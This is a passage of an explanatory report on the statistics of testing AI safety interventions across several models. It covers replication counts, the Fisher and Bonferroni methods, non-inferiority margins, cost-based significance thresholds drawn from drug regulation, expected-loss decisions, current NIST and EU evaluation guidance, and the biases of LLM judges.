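| At least 2 of 6 | B | 0.0013 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| At least 3 of 6 | C | 0.0047 | 4 | 0.019 | 0.0045 |
| At least 4 of 6 | D | 0.014 | 3 | 0.042 | 0.075 |
| At least 5 of 6 | E | 0.27 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
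| All 6 | F | 0.84 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The results support "at least three of six". That claim doesn't identify which three, but Holm's procedure, which gives the same count here, identifies them as A, B and C.

The claim for four models fails at the 2.5 per cent level but would pass at 5. Researchers testing for both benefit and harm usually allow 2.5 per cent for each direction. Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Directional replicability*, proved that this split is unnecessary when u is greater than (N + 1)/2 and the results are independent, because a majority of the models cannot benefit while another majority is harmed. With six models, this applies from u = 4, so a developer could test at the full 5 per cent whether at least four effects have the same sign, and the claim in the six-model example would pass. But the chance of falsely claiming a benefit could then be almost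 5 per cent, twice the usual limit. The developer would also have to commit to starting at four before seeing the data, and would have no count to report if that test failed.

A count can also show that an average depends on one result. Jaljuli and colleagues re-examined a meta-analysis that found a significant average effect across 17 studies. Their method supported the claim that there was a benefit in at least one study, but not the claim that there was a benefit in at least two. When the studies were left out one at a time, only one omission made the average non-significant.

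### Combining weak results

The Bonferroni version uses only one p-value at each step and ignores how promising the rest are. Fisher's method uses all the p-values in the hardest group. It calculates

−2 × Σ ln p₍ᵢ₎, summed from i = u to N

and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. Several fairly small p-values can then add up to strong evidence.

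Suppose all six models had gained 4 points, with the usual standard error of 2.5. Each one-sided p-value would be 0.055, so no model would pass alone and the Bonferroni count would be zero. Fisher's method would support the claim that the intervention works in at least five of the six models (p = 0.020), but the developer could not name any one of them.

The same pattern can appear in real data. Dror and colleagues compared Mate and Redshift, two programs that analyse sentence structure, on seven genres of English text. Mate scored higher on all seven, but only two of the differences were significant. The Bonferroni count was one and the Fisher count was five. *Quantifying replicability in systematic reviews* (2015) describes a medical review of 11 studies. Only three were significant alone, but a similar calculation supported an effect in at least six.

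In the six-model example, however, Fisher's method does not raise the count. It gives stronger evidence that the intervention works on at least three models but weaker evidence that it works on at least four, because the poor results in E and F dilute the good one in D. Jaljuli and colleagues prefer a variant that ignores p-values above a cut-off, which suits interventions that may help some models and harm others. With a cut-off of 0.025, the p-value for at least four models is 0.041, about the same as with Bonferroni.

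Fisher's method also requires independent results, and results are not independent when every model gets the same prompts. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons with no real differences, in which about two thirds of the results formed two groups and were moderately correlated within each. The Fisher count was too high in 23 per cent of repeats and the Bonferroni count in 5 per cent. A developer should therefore use Fisher's method only with a separate set of prompts for each model, and otherwise use the Bonferroni version.

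### Losses counted as wins

A count is misleading if the p-values behind it ignore which method did better. Dror and colleagues also compared two methods, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, for labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on in 23 languages. They found 11 significant differences. Their Bonferroni count was six, and they listed the six languages in which MIMICK "outperforms" its rival: Tamil, Hungarian, Basque, Indonesian, Chinese and Czech.

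MIMICK scored lower than CHAR→TAG in Tamil, Basque and Indonesian, three of those six languages, according to the original scores in *Mimicking Word Embeddings using Subword RNNs* (2017). In Tamil, its accuracy was 81.55 per cent, against 84.97 for CHAR→TAG. Only four of the 11 significant differences favoured MIMICK.

Applying the Bonferroni formula separately to each direction, at 2.5 per cent each, leads instead to the conclusion that MIMICK is better in at least three languages and worse in at least three. Jaljuli and colleagues call evidence inconsistent when it supports at least one gain and at least one loss, and they recommend finding out why the results differ. Ignoring the direction of the effect when testing a safety intervention would mean counting a model that became less safe as evidence that the intervention works.

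### Every model has to pass

The last row of the table, where the multiplier is 1, covers the claim that an intervention works in all six models. Every model must pass at the ordinary threshold, and no correction for multiple tests is needed. The claim is false if the intervention fails to help even one model. The developer could then make the claim only if that model passed by chance, which happens at most 2.5 per cent of the time. Adding models can only make it harder to reach a false claim of this kind, whereas it makes a false claim easier to reach when one success is enough.

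The all-models test must guard against an intervention that works well in five models and not at all in the sixth. A developer might object that the test is too strict, since a completely useless intervention would need six lucky passes. If the tests are independent and the only aim is to rule out a useless intervention, a significance threshold of 54 per cent per model would be enough, and a measured loss of 0.2 points would pass. But with that threshold, the developer would claim success in all six models more than half the time when the intervention works in only five.

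The strict rule has low power. If each test has 80 per cent power and the tests are independent, all six succeed only 26 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent requires about 96 per cent power in each test, and therefore about 80 per cent more questions per model.

### Helping most models and harming none

For many safety interventions, the claim that they help every model is stricter than necessary. An operator may accept a prompt that does nothing for some models, as long as it makes none of them much less safe. A more useful claim would be that the intervention helps most of the tested models and harms none of them by more than a stated margin.

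The count alone does not show whether the intervention harms any of the other models. Djordjilović and colleagues point out that an effect can be positive in at least three of four studies and still be negative in the fourth. Jaljuli and colleagues partly address this by counting gains and losses separately. They say the evidence supports consistency if at least two studies show an effect in one direction and the lower bound on the number with an effect in the other direction is zero. The six-model example meets that standard, with at least three gains and a lower bound of zero losses, but that bound means only that the developer has not proved harm.

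Drug regulators have a stricter test, called non-inferiority, which is the lower half of an equivalence test. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft whose public consultation ended in May 2026, requires the whole 95 per cent confidence interval to lie above a limit set in advance. With a margin of 5 points, each model's interval must stay above −5. Model E passes because its interval reaches down only to −3.4, while Model F's reaches −7.4 and fails. If F's measured effect stayed at −2.5 points, the developer would need about four times as many questions to bring the interval just inside the margin.

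The no-harm test needs no correction for multiple comparisons across models, because every model has to pass. Combining it with the count needs no correction either, because both halves of the claim must succeed. In the six-model example, both halves fail. The count fails because "most" means at least four of six, and the results support only three.

Even a harmless intervention can easily fail the no-harm test. If the true effect in a model is zero and the standard error is 2.5 points, the model has a 52 per cent chance of passing with a 5-point margin. Two such models would both pass about 27 per cent of the time if the tests are independent. Doubling the number of questions would raise each model's chance of passing to about 80 per cent.

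An insensitive test, by contrast, can make a harmful intervention look safe. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial unable to detect real differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which increases the risk of a false claim of non-inferiority. If the test prompts are so mild that a model would answer them safely under almost any instructions, the interval will be narrow and close to zero whatever the intervention does to harder cases. In drug trials, the best check is to confirm that the trial can distinguish an established drug from a placebo. A developer could similarly include a change known to make models less safe and confirm that the test detects it. In *Mind the GAP*, the prompt that encouraged tool use could have served this purpose for five of the six agents, since it lowered their measured safety.

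### Fixing the claim before the results

The choice of margin can decide the outcome. In the six-model example, E and F fail with a margin of 2 points, only F fails with 5, and every model passes with 7.5. The developer therefore has to set the margin in advance, as in an equivalence test, by judging how large a loss in safety an operator could accept.

A developer who follows the stepwise procedure can let the data determine the lower bound on the count, and the guarantee still holds. But the developer must decide in advance how many successes would justify recommending the intervention. Otherwise, a developer who gets a result of "at least three" can decide afterward that three is enough. The developer should also choose between the Bonferroni and Fisher versions in advance, since trying both and reporting the higher count would weaken the guarantee.

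The choice of models can change the count even when every calculation is correct. Suppose the developer adds five close relatives of A to the six-model example, and the intervention produces a gain of 10 points in each. The evidence now supports the claim that the intervention works on at least eight of 11 models, up from at least three of six, although the intervention is no better. If the developer instead adds two unrelated models in which the intervention does nothing, the claim can fall to at least two of eight.

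Some of the datasets that Dror and colleagues count overlap. When they compared two methods for judging how similar words are, two of the six datasets they identified were a collection of word pairs and a subset of that collection. They warn that very similar datasets add little, and they consider counting most useful when the datasets come from different languages or subject areas. For the same reason, the developer could count model families rather than individual models. A family would count as a success only if every tested member passed, so its p-value would be the largest among its members.

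Leaving a model out can distort the conclusions even more. If the developer drops F after seeing the results, there is enough evidence to claim that the intervention helps at least three of the other five models, and all five pass the no-harm test with a 5-point margin. The developer could then write that the intervention helps most of the tested models and harms none by more than 5 points. With F included, neither claim has enough support. A pre-registered list of models should therefore also state the grounds for excluding one later, such as a technical failure that makes its answers unusable.

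## Drug approval: setting the threshold by the cost of errors

Whether a developer tests models separately, averages their results or counts successes, someone has to choose an error rate. The usual choices, 2.5 per cent for a one-sided test and 5 per cent for a two-sided one, are conventions that drug regulators also use. Economists who study drug approval have worked out what would justify a particular threshold and when it should fall as the number of tests rises.

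### Several chances of success

The FDA's 2022 guidance covers trials with several endpoints, the outcomes used to judge a drug. If a drug could pass by succeeding on any one of several independent endpoints, the chance of a useless drug passing would rise from 2.5 per cent with one endpoint to about 22 per cent with ten. The FDA therefore wants companies to specify every endpoint and analysis in advance and to keep the chance of any false success at 2.5 per cent.

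Whether a company must correct for multiple tests depends on how the results lead to approval. A treatment for burns might speed up healing or reduce scarring, and either benefit would be worth having, so a company that tests for both has two chances to succeed and must correct. A migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, in which case the company has only one way to succeed and doesn't need to correct. Companies also don't need to correct for exploratory endpoints, because they draw no conclusions from them.

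The FDA also worries about missed effects, but its remedy is to enrol more patients. The guidance does not weigh the harm of a missed effect against that of a false claim.

Tests on six models don't fit either pattern. They are closer to a trial in several groups of patients, which the guidance mentions but does not treat in detail. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, gave the example of a drug tested in men and women. Approving it for women does not require evidence that it works in men, and evidence from men alone would not be enough. The two approvals are separate decisions, each with its own result, as are the decisions facing the operators of models C and D. Niehaus and colleagues added that, across all the tests FDA relies on, at least one false conclusion is practically certain. If the regulator corrected for all those tests,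 it would approve almost nothing, so a large number of tests can't by itself justify a correction.

### Making useless trials unprofitable

Tetenov (2014) offered an economic reason for strict tests in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*. A company usually knows more about its drug than the regulator does, and it may profit from approval even if the drug is useless. If useless drugs had a good chance of passing, companies would test them anyway and hope for a lucky result.

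In his model, the regulator announces the test and the company then decides whether to pay for a trial. Suppose the trial costs C, approval is worth b to the company, and a useless drug passes with probability α. A trial of a useless drug earns αb on average. If α is below C/b, the company loses money on average, so it will not run the trial.

Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, a paper they revised in February 2026, extended this argument to several treatments or groups of patients. The company pays C for the whole experiment and gains b for each successful test. If it runs m tests and nothing works, it can expect αm false successes, worth αmb. It breaks even when

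α = C / (b × m)

The threshold for each test is therefore the cost of the experiment divided by the product of the benefit per approval and the number of tests. If the threshold were laxer, companies could profit from testing useless treatments. The regulator in this model doesn't make it stricter because it also wants useful research to go ahead, and a stricter threshold would discourage some companies whose treatments work.

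The cost C can depend on the number of tests. If the whole cost is fixed, doubling the number of tests halves α, which is the Bonferroni correction. If there is no fixed cost and every test adds the same amount, doubling the number of tests also doubles C, so α stays the same. For example, a company that tests ten useless drugs has to pay for ten trials to get ten chances of a false success.

Publishing each model's results in a separate paper may not exempt a developer from a correction for multiple testing. According to Viviano and colleagues, a correction across studies may be appropriate when the studies share costs. If six papers all use a test set that the developer built once, the last five results cost little to produce and gave the developer extra chances at a positive result.

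### Costs and profits in drug trials

Real drug trials fall between these two extremes. Viviano and colleagues used published data on US trials, in which fixed costs made up 46 per cent of the average cost of a late-stage trial. They assumed that the average trial tests three groups. If such a trial costs 100 units, 46 are fixed and each group adds 18. A trial with one group would cost 64 units, of which about 72 per cent is fixed. The threshold then falls in line with the cost per test:

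| Number of tests | Total cost (units) | Cost per test (units) | Threshold | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 82 | 41 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 100 | 33 | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 154 | 26 | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Very many | | close to 18 | close to 1.4% | close to 0 |

The threshold is also looser for larger trials, because they cost more. With a starting level of 2.5 per cent and two tests, it is 1.6 per cent at the standard sample size, 1.2 per cent at half that size and 2.3 per cent at double. Relaxing the threshold for an expensive trial follows from the same argument as the correction for multiple tests, though statisticians do not normally do it.

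The starting level should also depend on costs and profits. In the lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) estimated that late-stage trials cost $119.2 million on average and that approval was worth about $802 million, which gives a threshold of 14.9 per cent. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earned about 5.5 times as much, which lowers the threshold to 2.7 per cent.

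*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same reasoning to limit the share of approved drugs that don't work. If companies don't lose money overall, their trials must succeed at least C/b of the time on average. Useless drugs pass at most α of the time, so they can make up at most αb/C of all approvals. Setting α at a quarter of C/b caps that share at 25 per cent. Bates and colleagues consider this tolerable because rejecting an effective drug usually harms society more than approving an ineffective one.

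They concluded that the usual American requirement of two successful trials is stricter than necessary for a typical drug but too lax for the most profitable ones. If each trial has a 2.5 per cent false positive rate, a useless drug has a 0.0625 per cent chance of passing two independent trials. If approval would bring in $100 billion, that chance is worth $62.5 million, more than the $50 million they assume the trials cost.

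### The cost of testing another model

Viviano and colleagues did not apply their formula to AI, but the calculation carries over to the six-model example. Suppose a developer would use a one-sided level of 2.5 per cent for a single model. With the same cost structure as a drug trial, the level for six models is 1.0 per cent. Models A, B and C pass, compared with A and B under Bonferroni and A to D without a correction. Other cost structures give other thresholds:

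| Fixed share of the cost of testing one model | One-sided threshold for six models | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Bonferroni) | 0.42% | A, B |
| 95% | 0.52% | A, B, C |
| 72% (drug trials) | 1.0% | A, B, C |
| 20% | 2.1% | A, B, C, D |
| 0% (no correction) | 2.5% | A, B, C, D |

Testing a prompt or a filter on another model usually adds little to the cost of a study. Once Cartagena and Teixeira had built their scenarios, they could have added a seventh agent by doing little more than rerunning the same prompts. In such cases the fixed share of the cost is high, so the threshold should be close to Bonferroni's.

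Training methods can be much more expensive to test, because a developer who wants three training runs with the method and three without must pay for all six on every new model. If retraining accounts for most of the cost, little correction is needed. In the example, D passes if the fixed share is below about 53 per cent.

A second set of data from Viviano and colleagues shows that the balance can vary within one field. They analysed funding proposals for experiments on social programmes, mostly in poorer countries. Doubling the number of treatments was associated with only a 10 to 17 per cent increase in total cost, so the right correction was only slightly milder than Bonferroni's. In rich countries, they found almost no relation between cost and the number of treatments after allowing for staff costs. They suggest that researchers there can often use existing administrative records instead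 of running new surveys. Developers who test prompts on existing benchmarks are in a similar position.

The starting level of 2.5 per cent may be too lax for AI tests. If a test costs $5,000 and a successful claim is worth $1 million to the developer, the threshold for a single model is 0.5 per cent. If almost all of that cost is fixed, the threshold for six models is about 0.08 per cent, and only A passes.

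### Hidden attempts and other objections

The formula assumes that the company declares all its tests in advance. American drug companies have to register their trials, but a developer can easily test an intervention in private and report only the attempt that succeeded.

Tetenov points out that repeating a trial does not help a company with a useless drug if every attempt costs the full amount, because if one attempt loses money on average, so does each repeat. This no longer holds when repeats are cheap. Suppose a test costs $95,000 to build and $5,000 to run, and a successful claim is worth $4 million. At a significance level of 2.5 per cent, one attempt with a useless intervention breaks even on average. A hidden second attempt costs only $5,000 but adds about $98,000 to the expected payoff. Ten attempts cost $145,000 and have a 22 per cent chance of at least one success, for an expected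 payoff of about $895,000. A public list of planned tests would help only if the developer could not run the test before registering it.

Companies could also disguise one experiment as several to avoid the correction. Viviano and colleagues note that a regulator could recognise repeated tests of the same drug from its chemical formula, but would find it harder to tell that different drugs had been tested on the same patients. If several AI papers used the same set of prompts, that would be a clue that they shared fixed costs.

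If the regulator doesn't know the costs and benefits, it can use a low estimate of the cost or a high estimate of the benefit. Either choice still deters useless trials but also discourages some useful ones. The benefit is especially hard to estimate for a safety intervention, because its value to the developer may come from reputation, sales or permission to release a model.

Nor does every success necessarily bring the same reward. A developer may need only one to write a favourable headline. In that case, the regulator should limit the chance of at least one false success, which for independent tests gives a threshold of

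1 − (1 − C/b)^(1/m)

With six models and the cost structure of drug trials, this is still about 1.0 per cent.

The regulator in this model also prepares for the worst case, in which nothing works. Tetenov showed that a regulator who expects some proposals to be good should set a laxer threshold. The strict rule becomes nearly optimal when almost all potential proposals are bad. That may be true of drugs, since Bates and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 abandoned candidates for each one that enters late-stage trials. It may also be true of prompts, since anyone can write one in minutes.

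A more serious problem for operators is that Viviano and colleagues' model adds up gains and losses across groups. They prove only that the expected total is not negative when a treatment helps some groups and harms others. An intervention that helps models A to E and harms model F could meet this condition and still leave F's operator worse off.

The formula does not include the severity of a mistake. Two interventions that cost the same to test and earn the developer the same reward get the same threshold, even if one's failure would cause a few rude answers and the other's would help someone build a weapon. Deterring useless tests is a reasonable aim for a regulator facing many companies, but an operator who already has the results and must decide what to do with them needs a rule that includes the consequences of a mistake.

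### Weighing the two errors

The simplest such rule compares expected losses. Let p be the probability that the intervention works in a given model, L_false the loss from relying on it when it does not work, and L_missed the loss from rejecting it when it does. The expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false from adopting the intervention and p × L_missed from rejecting it. Adopting it is better when

p > L_false / (L_false + L_missed)

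If falsely claiming that an intervention works is as bad as missing a real effect, the operator should adopt any intervention that is more likely than not to work. If the false claim is 19 times as bad, the probability that the intervention works has to exceed 95 per cent.

Conventional tests imply a strong preference for avoiding false claims. Under one standard approach, which minimises the worst expected loss, a one-sided 5 per cent test makes sense if every false claim counts 19 times as much as every missed effect. But this treats tiny and huge mistakes as equally bad. *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* (Tetenov, 2012) instead makes each loss proportional to the size of the effect. It reports that a 5 per cent test then implies that false claims count 102 times as much as missed effects, and a 1 per cent test 970 times. The ratios are higher because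 an intervention that does serious harm will rarely pass a test, so most false claims concern effects close to zero, where the loss is small. With equal weights, the best rule is to adopt whichever option did better in the test, however small the difference. Even if false claims count three times as much as missed effects, the best significance threshold is 34 per cent.

By the same calculation, the one-sided 2.5 per cent level in the six-model example implies that a false claim is about 280 times as bad as a missed effect of the same size. After a Bonferroni correction for six models, the ratio is about 3,000. Few developers who use these thresholds would say that a false claim is 3,000 times as bad.

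The expected-loss rule needs a probability that the intervention works, and a p-value does not give one without further assumptions. The table gives two estimates for each model. The middle column uses only the model's own result and assumes that all values of the true effect were equally plausible beforehand. The last column uses partial pooling with τ = 3.8 points.

| Model | Probability of a gain, own result only | Probability of a gain, partially pooled |
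|---|---|---|
| A | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| B | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| C | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| D | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| E | 73% | 88% |
| F | 16% | 45% |

Both columns would be too favourable to an intervention drawn from a large pool of mostly useless ones. Suppose one candidate in ten adds 7 points and the other nine do nothing. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a candidate that passes a one-sided test at 2.5 per cent has a 78 per cent chance of working, and one that passes at the Bonferroni threshold for six tests has a 94 per cent chance. If most candidates are useless, a strict threshold can therefore be sensible even for someone who does not especially fear false claims.

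### Adding a safeguard or releasing a dangerous model

The same six results can support different decisions. Suppose an operator is deciding whether to add a safety paragraph that is, as far as anyone knows, harmless. Adding a paragraph that does nothing wastes a little computing time, while leaving out one that works lets users suffer harm that was easy to prevent. If the second error is three times as bad as the first, the operator should add the paragraph whenever it has more than a 25 per cent chance of working. That includes model E, where no significance test so far has found an effect.

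The decision is harder for Model F, because its result casts doubt on the assumption that the paragraph is harmless. The probability that the paragraph improves F's safety is below 25 per cent on F's own data and above 25 per cent after pooling. The sizes of the possible gain and loss also matter. On F's own data, the expected loss in safety from adding the paragraph is 13 times the expected gain. After pooling, the expected loss is about 1.0 points and the expected gain about 0.7. An operator who does not trust the pooling should leave the paragraph out or test F again.

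A cheap intervention can also cause losses that a safety score doesn't measure, such as the drop in tool use in *Mind the GAP*. Operators should include these losses in L_false, which may raise the required probability well above 25 per cent.

Now suppose a developer wants to release a model that could help people do serious harm, and argues that the intervention makes it safe enough. If the claim is false, the harm may be severe and irreversible. If the intervention works but the developer rejects it, the main harm is a delay while someone runs a better test or finds another safeguard. If accepting a false claim is 99 times as bad as rejecting a true one, p has to exceed 99 per cent. A, B and C pass on their own results, and D passes only with partial pooling.

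If the release depends on a large gain, 99 per cent confidence in some gain is not enough. Suppose the model would be safe enough only if the intervention adds at least 5 points. Based on each model's own results, the probability of such a gain is 97.7 per cent for A, 84 per cent for B, 73 per cent for C and 58 per cent for D, so none passes at 99 per cent. If the developer doubled the number of questions and still measured a gain of 10 points in A, the probability for A would rise to 99.8 per cent.

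Developers' incentives also support a stricter threshold for claims that allow a release. A developer gains little from falsely claiming that a free safety paragraph works, but may gain a great deal from a false claim that allows a release. If the release is worth $1 billion and the test costs $100,000, the formula from Viviano and colleagues gives a threshold of 0.01 per cent for a single model. Only A would pass, even without a correction for testing six models.

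When the losses from different models add up, the developer can decide on each model separately, so the expected-loss rule needs no correction for the number of models. It does need one if the first failure would do most of the damage, for instance if any one of six released models could give away the same dangerous instructions. If each model has a 99 per cent probability of being safe and failures are independent, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 6 per cent. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the developer would need a probability of about 99.8 per cent for each model, which means dividing the permitted chance of failure by six, as the Bonferroni correction does.

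## What AI developers and public bodies now ask for

An operator can work out a suitable threshold for a decision only if the test results include a realistic estimate of how much they could vary by chance. Public bodies in the United States and Europe have begun to issue guidance on testing language models, and Anthropic has published its own. Most of this guidance covers chance variation from the models' answers and the choice of questions. Much less of it covers variation from training runs or the choice of models.

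### New questions for the same models

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). This statistical guide distinguishes two meanings of a test score. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that the test could have included.

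A result can be significant for the questions tested but not for similar questions in general. Suppose a developer asks a model 800 questions, each ten times with a safety paragraph and ten times without, and the share of safe answers rises by 1.5 points. Assume that difficulty is spread evenly and that the paragraph's effect varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points. For these 800 questions, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the answers, so the standard error is 0.65 points and the gain is significant (p = 0.02). For similar questions in general, the standard error is 1.24 points and the p-value is 0.23, so the paragraph might not help on another test of the same kind. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the guide, notes that two models can likewise differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

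The guide recommends considering generalized linear mixed models for estimating generalized accuracy. These predict the log-odds of a correct answer from the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and treat the difficulties as draws from a distribution. They need more assumptions than a plain average but usually give narrower intervals. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency in repeated answers to the same question. A set of language models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two tasks in a reasoning benchmark, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to each question were more consistent on the table task, but their performance varied more between questions. An evaluator with money for more testing would therefore gain more on the table task from new questions than from repeated answers to existing ones.

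Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models, but "generalized" extends only to new questions. Both kinds of accuracy describe a particular model that someone has already trained. An analyst could extend the method to new models by adding a term for how each model responds to an intervention:

log-odds of a safe answer = aᵢ + qⱼ + (δ + dᵢ)x

Here aᵢ is the usual safety of model i, qⱼ reflects how easy question j is to answer safely, and x is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it. The average effect is δ, and dᵢ is how far the effect on model i departs from it. The spread of dᵢ corresponds to τ in a meta-analysis, on a log-odds scale. With 22 models, an analyst could estimate that spread reasonably well if the models were not too closely related. The NIST study had no intervention to test, so it did not need dᵢ.

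### How often to repeat a test

NIST's voluntary advice on running tests is in a separate document, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from a group of Princeton University researchers, describes the draft's statistical advice. The draft names two sources of variation that add together: randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test questions. It treats the number of answers per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement, because two agents with the same average can behave very differently.

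Suppose one agent always fails the same 30 per cent of tasks, while another has a 30 per cent chance of failing any task on each attempt. Both are safe on 70 per cent of attempts. If users try every task five times, the first agent is safe on all five attempts for 70 per cent of tasks, and the second for only about 17 per cent. A developer can block the first agent's failures one by one, but the second needs a more general remedy. If a mitigation changed one pattern into the other, an average gain could hide the change.

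The researchers also tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. A more capable successor may therefore be no more consistent than the model it replaces, which is a reason to test a mitigation again on each release. However, the researchers measured consistency by running each finished model repeatedly, without retraining it.

According to the letter, the draft also warns that the statistics may leave out variation due to the prompt's format or the agent's working environment. This matters for a safety paragraph because its wording is the intervention. Even a very precise test of one wording may not show whether a light edit would weaken the effect.

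In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators. It still linked to the January draft of AI 800-2. The network asks evaluators to state their purpose in advance and to balance statistical power against their budget. The guide mostly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results.

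Some of the network's advice still applies to mitigations. It says that evaluators should score answers the same way across models, but may adapt the prompt when they want to see the best that each model can do. A developer who adapts a safety paragraph to each of six models is testing a procedure for writing such paragraphs, not whether any one of them would work on a seventh model. The network also asks evaluators who refine a test in stages to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A similar record for drafts of a mitigation would show readers how many attempts came before the reported one.

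NIST opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment in November. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US federal agencies now use for AI. Uplift studies measure how much AI improves people's performance on a task, not whether a mitigation works.

### Validity and enforcement in Europe

The European Union has more power to require evidence. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Xinhua reports in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) that developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

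The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these obligations. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

These terms can justify quite demanding tests, but they do not specify how many models or training runs a developer needs. Internal validity usually means that the thing the test varied caused the measured change. For a training method, a strict reader could take this to require several seeds, because the change in a single run might be due to luck. The network defines external validity as whether test results hold in real-world conditions, which is different from whether they hold in another model. Reproducibility could mean that someone else gets the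 same score from the same trained model, or that someone who repeats the training gets a similar effect. The second is much harder to achieve.

Martino Lena argues that the Commission's AI Office can't easily see some of the choices developers make, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Developers don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

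The rule for when to stop testing can change a result considerably. Suppose a developer tests a useless intervention in five equal batches, checks the accumulated results after each batch and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is then about 14 per cent instead of 5. With ten batches it is about 19 per cent. Even if the final report gave the correct number of questions and a correctly calculated interval, readers would be misled unless they knew the stopping rule.

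### Grouped questions, small tests and biased judges

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) summarised Miller's paper in five recommendations: calculate standard errors from the central limit theorem (averages over many independent questions roughly follow a bell curve), allow for related questions, reduce the randomness of answers, compare models on the same questions, and work out in advance how many questions the test needs. All five concern the questions and answers within an evaluation.

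Several questions about the same passage provide less information than questions about different passages, so Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each passage as a group. On some popular tests these are more than three times as large as the usual ones. If the standard error of 2.5 points in the six-model example ignored such grouping and had to be tripled to 7.5, even A's gain of 10 points would not be significant (p = 0.18). In *Mind the GAP*, the two wordings of each scenario would form a group, so even the cautious sample size of 84 answers may be too high.

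Comparing scores on the same questions has the opposite effect. The variance of the difference between two scores is

2σ²(1 − r)/n

where σ² is the variance of a single question's score, n the number of questions and r the correlation between the two sets of scores. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests. At those values, a developer needs 30 to 70 per cent fewer questions than with two separate sets. The correlation between a model with a mitigation and the same model without it may well be higher.

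The central limit theorem is adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but not for the small, specialised ones that Bowyer and colleagues warn about. Tests of dangerous behaviour are often small and specialised, and good safeguards make the problem worse because nearly every answer is safe. If a model refuses all 20 requests in a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the safeguard could never fail. An exact 95 per cent confidence interval includes failure rates of up to 17 per cent. The model would have to refuse about 370 requests in a row to lower that limit to 1 per cent.

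Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods for small tests, including Bayesian ones. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* notes that NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask evaluators for confidence intervals without recommending a method for small tests. The paper also finds that an existing Bayesian method for paired answers becomes less accurate above about 125 questions, so a developer can't use one formula for every test.

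The same paper deals with an error that the usual confidence intervals leave out. Developers often use a language model to judge whether answers are safe, and that judge can be biased. Suppose 60 per cent of answers are safe with or without a safety paragraph, but the paragraph makes refusals more explicit, so the judge wrongly fails 5 per cent of the safe answers instead of 10 per cent. The measured safety rate then rises from 54 to 57 per cent. Asking more questions makes this false gain more statistically significant. Testing more models doesn't expose the error, because the same judge scores them all, and a developer could report a gain in six models out of six when there was none.

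High agreement between the judge and human raters doesn't rule this out. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the paper found that the risk of false positives was greatest when agreement was almost perfect. It recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people label a small sample of the answers and the analyst uses that sample to estimate the judge's average error and correct the full set of scores. In the example, the correction would on average add 6 points to the score without the paragraph and 3 points to the score with it, so the gain would disappear.

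### Error bars in published results

Much published work runs no statistical tests, so these distinctions do not yet matter for it. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a survey in which only 16 per cent of 445 benchmark papers ran any. The share could be higher or lower among papers on safety interventions.

When AI developers do draw error bars, they usually extend them one standard error on each side, which Arawjo considers misleading. Such a bar has only a 68 per cent chance of containing the true value, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. If two independent bars just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16 when they show one standard error and about 0.006 when they show 95 per cent intervals. Readers who don't know which kind a chart uses therefore can't judge the difference by eye.

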